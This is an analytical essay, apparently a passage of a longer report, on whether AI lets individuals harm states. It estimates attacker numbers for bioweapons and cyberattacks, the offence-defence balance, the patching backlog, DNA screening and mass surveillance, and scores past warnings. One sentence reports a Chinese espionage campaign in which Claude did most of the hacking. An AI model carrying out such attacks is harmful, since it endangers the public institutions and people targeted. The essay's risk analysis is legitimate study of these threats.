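If we divide Esvelt's 1% a year among the 30,000 people he thinks could make a virus, each has about a one in three million chance of releasing one in a given year. That is almost the same as Righetti's rate for biologists. The agreement gives the estimates only limited support, because both men rely partly on the same few historical cases, and because Esvelt estimates releases while Righetti estimates attempts, most of which he expects to fail.

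### Models of many weak attackers

Even if we knew the motive rate, we would still have to decide whether to worry more about a few strong attackers or many weak ones. To compare them, Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled an attack as a chain of independent steps, from intention to a biological event, all of which an attacker must complete. According to Montague (2023), they concluded that each disgruntled student or amateur biologist is a tiny threat, but together such people make up most of the danger.

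The number of steps matters a lot in a model like this. To use my own figures, suppose that a million weak attackers each have a 50% chance of passing any given step, while ten strong attackers each have a 95% chance. If all of them tried a five-step attack, about 31,000 weak attackers and eight strong ones would succeed. With 20 steps, only about one weak attacker and three or four strong ones would succeed.

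If AI did ten of the 20 steps for everyone, the number of weak attackers who succeed would rise from about one to almost 1,000, while the number of strong attackers who succeed would rise only to six.

As Montague notes, Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that a single step much harder than the rest could overturn their conclusion. Suppose a weak attacker has a one in a million chance of passing one step of the five-step attack, and a strong attacker has a 50% chance. Then we'd expect about four strong attackers to succeed and probably no weak ones. Finding a virus that could cause a pandemic looks like a step of this kind, which is one reason the head count for biology depends so heavily on whether anyone has published such a virus.

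The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Righetti points out that someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely to succeed at the other steps. If we multiply the average chances of success at each step, we will underestimate how many people from a large and varied group would complete them all.

John Sotos, a physician, applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). The two inputs to his model are in effect the number of people who could end a civilisation and the yearly chance that each of them does. A civilisation's expected lifetime is less than one divided by the product of the two. With a million such people, each with a one in a hundred million yearly chance, it is less than 100 years. Sotos estimated the number of people from data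 on biomedical publications, and found a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. He suggested that this could explain why we see no signs of aliens.

The arithmetic is correct, but Sotos assumes that defences never catch up and that the danger stays constant. He also treats people who know biotechnology as able to end civilisation, which is far more than anyone has shown they could do. Nobody has measured the yearly chance, so the short lifetime comes largely from the number Sotos chose.

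### Reasons to expect fewer attacks

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that the people whom AI could help most with a biological attack may not want to carry one out. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It may also take months of patient work. Righetti assumes that, of the people who would spend a month on such a project, only about 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year.

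Terrorist groups have shown similar preferences. Righetti cites evidence that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Covid-19 showed what a pandemic can do, yet it doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. A lone attacker might be less reluctant because he has fewer allies to protect. Righetti also cites online communities that have discussed using pathogens and accepted that their own side would die.

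This objection is a good reason to choose a low value for a, and especially not to count everyone who starts. If an attack takes a year of effort, and 8% of those who work on it for a month would last the year, one start per million people becomes 0.08 serious attempts per million.

I have counted only people with at least an even chance of success, so s is at least 50% by definition. Most plots do fail. In one database that Righetti uses, 48 individuals tried to get a biological agent and ten succeeded. Only 11% of terrorist attacks in the United States kill anyone. But these figures mostly describe people who weren't capable, and I have already excluded them. Reducing s because of their failures would count their incompetence twice.

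A more serious objection to the formula is that attempts aren't independent. Amodei notes that violent people copy each other, so serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no change in technology explains the shift. Righetti similarly describes terrorism as coming in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

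Suppose there is a 10% chance that mass killing by some new method becomes fashionable during a decade, and that otherwise nobody tries it. If it does become fashionable, the rate is ten times the one in a million we started with. The expected number of successful attacks per decade stays the same, but they all fall in the one decade in ten when the method is fashionable. The chance of at least one successful attack in a decade therefore falls from 26% to 9.5% with 30,000 capable people, and from over 99.9% to 10% with a million.

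The same calculation applies if attempts are independent but we don't know the rate. If we think there is a 90% chance that almost nobody would try, we can't be 99.9% sure of an attack, however many people are capable. So a large number of capable people can't make an attack nearly certain unless we are also confident that some of them have a motive.

Amodei replies that relying on attackers' preferences is "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists may be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September were. AI might also make it possible to design biological weapons that target people with a particular ancestry, which would give some killers a new reason to choose them. And even if a motive is very rare, it takes only one person who has it to carry out an attack. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible,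 but he thinks the risk becomes serious over several years and millions of people.

He is right that a fashion for mass poisoning or plague could start without warning, and that a government can't do much to prevent one. But the point that it only has to happen once applies to every catastrophe, however unlikely. It is a reason to take precautions against a small chance, but it doesn't show that the chance is large.

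### Applying the rates to the head counts

Righetti's results give a lower value for a·s. He considers AI that helps with planning and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He estimates that this would increase the number of people able to make and release a virus from 89,000 to about 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to about 1%. That is roughly 0.01 per million a year for each capable person, a hundredth of my illustrative rate. His 1% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6%.

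We can apply both rates to the earlier estimates for biology. If the public knows of a suitable virus, a middle guess is that about 20,000 people could use it without AI and another 10,000 could with AI. The chance of a successful attack over ten years is then between 0.3% and 26%, and about a third of the expected attacks would come from people whom AI made capable. The low figure is probably too low, because Righetti's rate allows for attackers who choose a virus that doesn't spread. If no suitable virus is publicly known, there are at most about 100 capable people, and the chance of a successful attack over the decade is no more than 0.1%.

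Stopping a government service for a few days is different, because an attacker can do it for money, as ransomware gangs already do regularly. AI may have made 80,000 people able to harm a small state. If one in a thousand of them tried each year and half succeeded, there would be 40 successful attacks a year. So at this level of harm, the number of capable people could matter a great deal even if none of them wanted to destroy civilization.

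## Compare what individuals gain with what states gain

The estimate of 40 successful attacks a year on small states assumes that their defences stay much as they are. But states get AI too, and a person's power to harm a state depends partly on how well it can defend itself. If a government makes its computers harder to break into, some people who could have harmed it no longer can, even with the same skills and tools.

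We need to know how AI changes the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why the ratio of attack spending to the defence it can overcome can change as both sides spend more. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. Suppose one country walls off half its border and another walls off all of it. The full wall costs only twice as much, but an invader can walk around the half wall and has to get through the full one.

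They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system has V hidden flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, defenders find D at random, and defenders repair whatever they find. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then, on average:

usable flaws = A × (V − D)/V

Let V be 100, and suppose there are 20 attackers and 20 defenders, who each find one flaw. People on the same side share their results, so they never find the same flaw twice. The attackers find 20 flaws, but the defenders have repaired a fifth of those, which leaves 16. If each side grows to 80 people, the attackers find 80 flaws, but the defenders have repaired four-fifths of those, so the attackers still have only 16 they can use.

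Missiles work differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). The table assumes that P is 50%, that every surviving missile hits, and that the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow together.

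| Attackers and defenders, or missiles and interceptors, on each side | Usable software flaws | Missiles that hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern in software that they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides tend to find different ones, but defenders benefit later because the number of flaws is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence ever reaches this second stage, because too many interceptors around a ship would get in each other's way.

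Repairing most flaws may not prevent most of the harm, though, because an attacker may need only one. If defenders have repaired 80 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten of the 100 at random still has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. If they have repaired 99, the chance is 10%. When thousands of people are looking for flaws, defenders have to find and repair nearly all of them.

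### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI could eventually let defenders find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers add new ones. If it does, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively. They also think automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders further because a defender's AI would already have found whatever an attacker's AI finds.

But they assume that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, and evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets other organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic reported that progress had been limited by how fast people could find flaws, but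 now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them.

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study of this bottleneck by the security company Tuskira. Over about nine weeks, Anthropic reported 1,596 verified flaws, about 25 a day, to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. The maintainers published about one and a half fixes a day. They usually acknowledged a report within hours, but only about 6% of the flaws had a published fix when the study ended. Tuskira estimates that a fix takes three to five months from the first private report to reach a company's working systems, partly because companies have to check that it doesn't break anything.

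The backlog has grown since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by 9 November. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if defenders find 80 of the 100 flaws but repair only 6% of those, attackers who also find 80 can use about 76 of them, compared with 16 if defenders repaired every flaw they found.

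That is probably too pessimistic. Some maintainers publish fixes without announcing them, and many of the flaws were only weeks old when Tuskira counted. VulnCheck's total also includes duplicates and reports that maintainers reject. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Tuskira and VulnCheck both sell security products, so they may benefit from alarm about unpatched flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also noticed that almost nothing had been patched, but found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

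An unrepaired flaw also does no harm until someone uses it. In *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (2026), Joos reports that attackers are known to have exploited only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But attackers are getting faster. Among the flaws they did exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80, and attackers exploited about 23% of them on or before the day of disclosure.

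We can't compare the 80 days directly with Tuskira's three to five months, because Tuskira counts from the private report, which usually comes earlier. The figures also don't measure how quickly governments install fixes, and a poor country's tax office is probably slower than a bank. So AI may favour defenders of computers in the long run, but as of 2026 it has greatly increased the number of flaws they know about and done much less to increase the number they repair.

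### Defending whole populations against a pandemic

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but we can ask whether such attacks would follow a similar pattern. One difference is that a software update can't fix the vulnerabilities of eight billion human bodies.

Suppose each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity and no defences. If defences such as masks, clean air and vaccines block a share b of that transmission, each person infects R × (1 − b) others. The outbreak dies out if this number is below one, that is, if b is greater than 1 − 1/R. For the original Covid-19 virus, with an R of about 2.8, defences would have to block about 64% of transmission. For a virus with an R of 6, at the top of the range of estimates for smallpox, they would have to block 83%.

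Suppose that R is 3, and that the chance of a deliberate release and the share of transmission that defences block both double. In a standard simple model of epidemics, raising the share blocked from 15% to 30% reduces the part of the population that a release would infect only from about 90% to 82%. Because releases are twice as likely, expected infections rise by about 83%. But if the share blocked rises from 35% to 70%, no release leads to a large outbreak, and expected infections fall almost to zero. Pandemics might therefore follow the same pattern as software, in which modest investment on both sides helps attackers and heavy investment helps defenders.

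The second stage is much harder to reach, because defences have to be in place almost everywhere before the virus arrives. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) compares how fast viruses and vaccines have moved. The Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected about half of Europeans and a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it. The US government's ambitious target is to make vaccines widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. The first Covid-19 vaccines took 586 days to develop and deliver to a billion people. They still saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, but a deadlier virus that spread as fast as Omicron would have done most of its damage before they arrived. An attacker could also release several viruses in several cities at once.

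Amodei reaches the same conclusion. A virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly and on a huge scale. He thinks AI could help computer defenders keep up with attackers, but he is less hopeful about biology.

Gopal and colleagues, who include Esvelt, are more hopeful about defences that don't depend on identifying the virus first. They would give protective equipment much better than ordinary masks to the people who supply food, water, power and policing. Everyone else could stay at home until there was enough for them too. They think most of the necessary technology already exists, but in 2023 they saw no government investing in it on a large scale. AI might design better vaccines and filters, but it can't by itself supply every lorry driver and nurse with a respirator.

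### Whether to protect the model or the target

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best place for most defences is "downstream" of the AI model, where an attacker has to use its output. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and training stop these emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Nobody tries to stop phishing by restricting software that writes emails, since almost everyone who writes emails is honest.

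They add that defenders have advantages too. A company can search its own code for flaws with full access, while an attacker usually works from outside. If developers made models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose a tool that determined attackers could build for themselves.

The obvious reply is that defences lag. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that new technology spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. On that view, hospitals and town councils will be slow to adopt the new defences they need. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for such changes. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and admit that American governments have done little to prepare.

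They point out that something similar has happened before. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down some of the biggest websites. Programs that search for software flaws have been better than people at parts of the job for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adapted by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and patching it more quickly.

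This history is good evidence that defenders of computers eventually catch up, but it also shows that attackers can have the advantage for years first. It is much weaker evidence about biology, because a society can recover from a computer worm and learn from it, while the first engineered pandemic might kill millions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If that is right, this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger, since defenders would get the new tools sooner.

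### Restricted access, safeguards and DNA screening

Governments and companies can also try to directly reduce the number of people who could harm a state, by making dangerous help from AI harder to get. In the middle estimate for computer attacks, 30% of AI users could get a capable model without effective safeguards, and AI gave about 80,000 more people the ability to stop a small state's services. If restricted releases and better safeguards cut the 30% to 3%, that number would fall to about 8,000.

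However, an open-weight model that matches the restricted one would undo most of this, and such models have recently taken four to seven months to appear. Schneier also doubts that developers could build models that can repair flaws but not exploit them, any more than a medical school could teach doctors to treat poisoning without teaching them how to poison.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable. If a fix takes three to five months to reach users, a lag of four to seven months is just long enough for defenders to use the best model to find and repair flaws before everyone has one like it. Defenders would get this advantage again with every new generation of models. But a flaw that nobody repairs in that time is still dangerous, and very few of the flaws in Anthropic's record are marked as fixed.

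Screening DNA orders avoids this weakness because it works at a physical step. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The check doesn't depend on whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor favour screening for this reason, and Amodei, who disagrees with them about AI, wants governments to require it.

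Voluntary screening has been poor. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal law required companies to screen. A customer needs only one company to fulfil an order, so even 36 refusals might not have stopped a persistent one. Screening also depends on recognising a sequence as dangerous, so it might miss a new virus designed with AI. Amodei therefore thinks screening should add to safeguards on models, not replace them.

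### The opposite forecast

Some people expect AI mainly to give governments and a few companies much more power over everyone else. Amodei is one of them, though he also argues forcefully that AI will give individuals destructive power. He thinks we should worry "likely substantially more" about the use of AI to seize or hold power than about individuals using it for destruction.

Amodei starts from the fact that rulers need people to carry out their orders. A dictator can't watch every citizen without many informers, or shoot protesters without soldiers willing to fire, and some of those people may refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit. A government could record public conversations and have AI read them all, then list everyone who disagrees with the government. A handful of people could command an army of autonomous drones. Personal AI assistants could shape what users believe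 over many years, and AI advisers could plan the whole strategy.

He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments, AI companies (implicitly including his own) and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He answers the objection that other countries would build defences by saying that they could do so only with AI of similar power. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country that gets ahead may stay ahead.

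Much of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, so the evidence for it is no better than for the most alarming forecasts about individuals. Amodei's remedies also suit his company, which supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. But parts of the forecast don't require much better AI, because governments already collect more recordings and messages than their staff can review, and current models can review them.

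Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most predictions of catastrophe, also put concentrated power and mass surveillance among the risks that matter more if AI develops like earlier technologies. They disagree with Amodei about the remedy. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies and agencies would leave fewer individuals able to harm states, but it would give those companies and agencies more power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make AI widely available for defence, which also makes it easier for attackers to get.

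Both forecasts could come true, because harming a state and controlling a population take different resources. An attacker might need to succeed only once, with one copy of a good model and one unrepaired flaw, so cheap models make attacks easier. To control a population, a government has to watch millions of people every day, which takes data centres, cameras, police and legal authority. AI makes this easier when it is used on a very large scale. For example, a lone hacker could shut down a country's tax system in the same year that its government becomes able to read every message its citizens send.

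Attacks by individuals would also give governments a popular reason to watch everyone, and repression might then give more people a motive to attack.

### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom follows the first of these steps to its conclusion. He argues that if technology ever gives many individuals the power to destroy civilisation, one way to survive is policing thorough enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack. Countries would also need much stronger global governance to deal with dangers from states. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers to anything suspicious.

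Bostrom doesn't recommend introducing such a system now, and he acknowledges that merely having one ready would create a risk of tyranny. But he thinks it could be the only protection if a technology like his "easy nukes" appeared.

The wages and equipment would be expensive, but false alarms might be a bigger problem. Suppose the software wrongly reports each person only once in 1,000 years. With eight billion people, that would still be about eight million false alarms a year. The highest of the earlier estimates for biology was about one attempt a year among a million capable people, so officers would investigate millions of innocent people for each real attacker. They would look into the homes of all these people, many of whom would be doing something as ordinary as chemistry homework.

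For a contagious virus, the system would also have to cover almost every country, since an attacker could work in one that refused to join. It also would not restrain the people who ran it. Amodei shares Bostrom's fear of mass destruction, but he regards domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate and would support a constitutional amendment against such abuses. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments rely on keeping technology out of people's hands, they will need increasingly harsh measures as the technology gets cheaper.

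Whether surveillance on this scale could be justified depends heavily on how many people would attack. If a suitable virus is publicly known, the earlier estimates range from about one successful attack every 33 years to about one every 3,000 years. At the higher rate, a government could argue that too many people would die without surveillance, but at the lower rate, surveillance would mean accepting a permanent danger of dictatorship to prevent an attack that might not come for many centuries.

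## Check what became of earlier warnings

Bostrom's "freedom tag" is an extreme answer to a fear much older than AI. Since at least the 1880s, people have predicted that some new technology would soon let private individuals overpower states. If nearly all of them were wrong, we should be more doubtful of the same prediction about AI, but how much more depends on why they were wrong.

### Dynamite in the 1880s

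Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. By the 1880s, anarchist newspapers in Chicago were printing instructions for making bombs with it. People feared dynamite but also exaggerated its power, according to PBS.

On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' meeting near Chicago's Haymarket. Seven policemen and at least four other people died, some of them probably from police gunfire. A court convicted eight anarchists, although nobody had identified the bomber. One of them, the newspaper editor Albert Parsons, told the judge that dynamite was "the diffusion of power", according to *The Accused, the accusers*, a collection of the defendants' courtroom speeches.

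He argued that workers couldn't afford an army when a Winchester rifle cost $18, but that anybody could make a dynamite bomb, which he had heard cost six cents. Gunpowder had let ordinary people shoot armoured knights from a safe distance, and he thought dynamite would make police, militias and private detectives as useless as the knights had become. He expected this to abolish authority and end war, but gave no date.

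Parsons said that General Philip Sheridan, the head of the US Army, had reported that people could carry enough dynamite in their pockets to destroy cities and armies. Sheridan's 1884 report seems to have been milder. He warned that rioters could demolish banks and public buildings and ruin the commerce of entire cities.

Illinois hanged Parsons in 1887, and the bombings continued. In November 1893 an anarchist threw two bombs into the audience at Barcelona's opera house and killed about 20 people. A month later another bombed the French Chamber of Deputies and killed nobody. In 1920 a wagon full of explosives blew up on Wall Street and killed 38 people. Investigators suspected anarchists but never solved the case. The historian Richard Bach Jensen counts fewer than 300 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. The historian Anna Geifman estimates that revolutionaries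 of all kinds killed or wounded about 17,000 people in Russia between 1901 and 1911, with guns as well as bombs.

The ability to kill spread, as Parsons predicted, but states did not fall because of it, as he also predicted they would. A bomber can kill the people nearby but can't control a street or collect taxes. Governments also responded by paying informers and restricting explosives. Gunpowder was a poor precedent for Parsons to use, since kings could afford more cannon than any nobleman, and many historians think it strengthened central governments.

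### Homemade nuclear weapons

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. The laboratory gave the job to young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience. They could use only published information, though experts told them how any test they described would have turned out. Three people worked on the project, usually no more than two at a time, and they finished in 1967. Weapons experts judged that a plutonium bomb built to the physicists' design would probably have worked, with an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

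The physicists built nothing, so the experiment showed only that the design was within reach. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued in John McPhee's book *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974) that a small group, or even one person, could also build a crude bomb from stolen nuclear material. Private companies were then handling such material with little security. Taylor thought at one point that it might already be too late to prevent a few homemade bombs, and at another that it would be too late in ten or fifteen years.

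More than 50 years later, nobody outside a government is known to have made a nuclear bomb. Taylor seems to have been right about the design, but people couldn't get the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. His warning may be part of the reason. The US government tightened its rules for guarding and transporting such material during the 1970s, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter halted plans to recycle nuclear fuel commercially, which would have put far more plutonium on the roads. Some material went missing after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, far less than a simple bomb needs.

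### Three forecasts after 11 September

The attacks of 2001 led experts to attach probabilities and dates to their warnings. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 experts on weapons and security. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at about 16% within five years and 29% within ten. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. In December 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction warned that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013.

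No nuclear attack happened by any of these dates, but that is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. If the average answer in Lugar's survey was right, there was still a 71% chance of ten years without an attack. If Allison's figure was just over half, the chance of a decade without an attack was just under half. The three forecasts also weren't independent, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate failures. They covered overlapping years and much the same terrorist groups, and Allison was a member of the 2008 commission.

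The commission's forecast also shows why it matters to define the harm. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator. Nobody died, but American law treats ricin used this way as a biological weapon, so on a literal reading the forecast came true eight months before its deadline. The commissioners were clearly worried about something much deadlier, which didn't happen.

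### The "digital Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress that badly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. That year the US National Research Council suggested that a terrorist might one day do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. Neither warning had a deadline, and neither did Leon Panetta's in 2012. Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which a hostile country or extremist group might derail trains and shut down the power grid, destroying property and killing people.

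In 2002 the US Naval War College and the research company Gartner simulated such an attack. The participants concluded that attackers could do serious local damage but would need about $200 million, five years of preparation and a country's intelligence resources. This suggested that the danger came almost entirely from governments rather than individuals.

Since then, far more people have become able to attack computers, and many have done so. In May 2021 the criminal gang DarkSide infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for about five days. Petrol stations ran dry, motorists queued, and the federal government declared a regional emergency so that lorry drivers could work longer hours, but the country kept functioning. No computer attack has yet killed people on the scale of the attack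 on Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died.

Schwartau and Panetta were therefore right that the computers were vulnerable, but so far less harm has followed than they predicted. They set no deadline for the attack, however, so nobody can prove them wrong.

### The 2018 report on malicious AI

In February 2018, researchers from universities and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Eric Auchard of Reuters, they considered plausible developments within five years. They worried that AI would automate hacking, produce convincing fake images and voices, turn commercial drones into targeted weapons and let attackers crash driverless cars. They expected attacks to get cheaper because AI would do work that had required human labour and expertise. People make a similar argument about AI today.

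By February 2023, the researchers' warnings about impersonation had proved the most accurate. In 2019 criminals stole about €220,000 from a British energy company by imitating the voice of its parent company's chief executive, apparently with AI. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, though it fooled few people. In 2018 attackers flew explosive drones at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but people, rather than AI, seem to have piloted them. No attacker is known to have crashed driverless cars.

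Automated hacking arrived later than predicted. The Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work came to light in September 2025, about two and a half years after the five years ended. Anyone who had marked the prediction as false in 2023 would have been right about the date, but the technology still arrived. The researchers also called these attacks plausible without saying how likely they were, so the report is useful as a list of dangers but hard to score as a forecast.

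### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

The clearest attempt to test a warning of this kind is a bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees says he first wrote about these dangers in 2002. He predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity.

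Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He thought laws wouldn't stop them, because governments would enforce rules on biotechnology about as badly as they enforce drug laws.

Pinker answered that people tend to regard pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which rewards predictions of doom. He argued that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to make a superbug. Rees replied that a single success could be enough if its effects spread around the world.

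Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed to wait.

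In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that their own terms were too vague, so they borrowed the rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

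Neither Rees nor Pinker seems to believe that the result reflects the facts. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory himself, blames the rule. Most of the 11 agencies had expressed no view, and he saw little chance that they would. Because the rule relied on official statements, the result depended partly on how willing officials were to make them.

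A different rule might not have helped Rees, though. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support a* (2021), a question about whether most American intelligence organisations would favour a laboratory leak, also resolved as "No". In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart (2026) quotes an intelligence memo from January 2025, in which the CIA and the Energy Department favoured a research-related accident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought that natural contact with an animal was more likely. Hart's newsletter is openly partisan, but the memo doesn't clearly support his side. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion when the US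 government released more documents in June 2026.

Unlike Rees and Pinker, scientists who studied COVID's origins for the World Health Organization lean towards an animal origin. In an article whose opening appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of the organisation's advisory group found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports this view, but that nobody can be certain without more data.

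Even proof of a leak would support Rees's side of the bet more than the claim about individuals. It would show that a few people's mistake could kill millions, but those people would have been professional scientists at a state institute who weren't trying to start a pandemic. While such an accident would be a good reason for stricter laboratory safety, it would be hardly any evidence that a lone attacker could do the same deliberately.

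### Mueller's case that we overstate such threats

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has argued for two decades that Americans habitually exaggerate threats from terrorists. In *Overblown* (2006) he blamed incentives as well as fear. Politicians and experts rarely suffer for warning of a disaster that never comes, but they may lose their careers if they dismiss a danger that turns out to be real. Journalists prefer frightening stories, and an industry of contractors and consultants sells protection. He pointed out that Islamist extremists killed a few hundred people a year outside war zones, roughly as many as drown in bathtubs in the United States.

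He also thinks the response often does more damage than the attack. The wars that followed 11 September killed far more people than the hijackers did, and the wars and security spending cost far more money than the hijackers destroyed.

In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller applied this scepticism to nuclear terrorism. He listed 20 tasks that a group would have to complete, from finding corrupt insiders and stealing uranium to building the bomb and delivering it undetected. If each task had a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all 20 would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If each had a one in three chance, the overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

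The result depends heavily on the assumption that every failure is final. If attackers can try each task twice, with an independent 50% chance each time, their chance of passing a task rises to 75%, and their chance of passing all 20 rises to about one in 315. Some failures are final, since an insider who refuses a bribe may call the police, so the true chance probably lies between the two results. Mueller's list is a good corrective to the idea that someone with a bomb design nearly has a bomb, but his one in a million isn't a measurement.

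One weakness of Pinker's comparison with bathtubs is that bathtub deaths are about the same every year, while a single attack can kill more people than decades of ordinary attacks. Pinker accepts that wars and pandemics follow a distribution with a thick tail, in which extreme events are rare but not astronomically so. With such a distribution, the average over a few quiet decades can be far below the long-run average.

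Sceptics have also been wrong. In 1999 a US commission on national security predicted that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, during the following 25 years. In July 2001, two months before the September 11 hijackings, Larry Johnson, a former counterterrorism official, argued in the *New York Times* that the terrorist threat was declining. Mueller treats the hijackings as an aberration, and the absence of any comparable attack in the United States in the quarter of a century since supports him. But we can't use a theory of why people exaggerate threats to work out which threats they are exaggerating.

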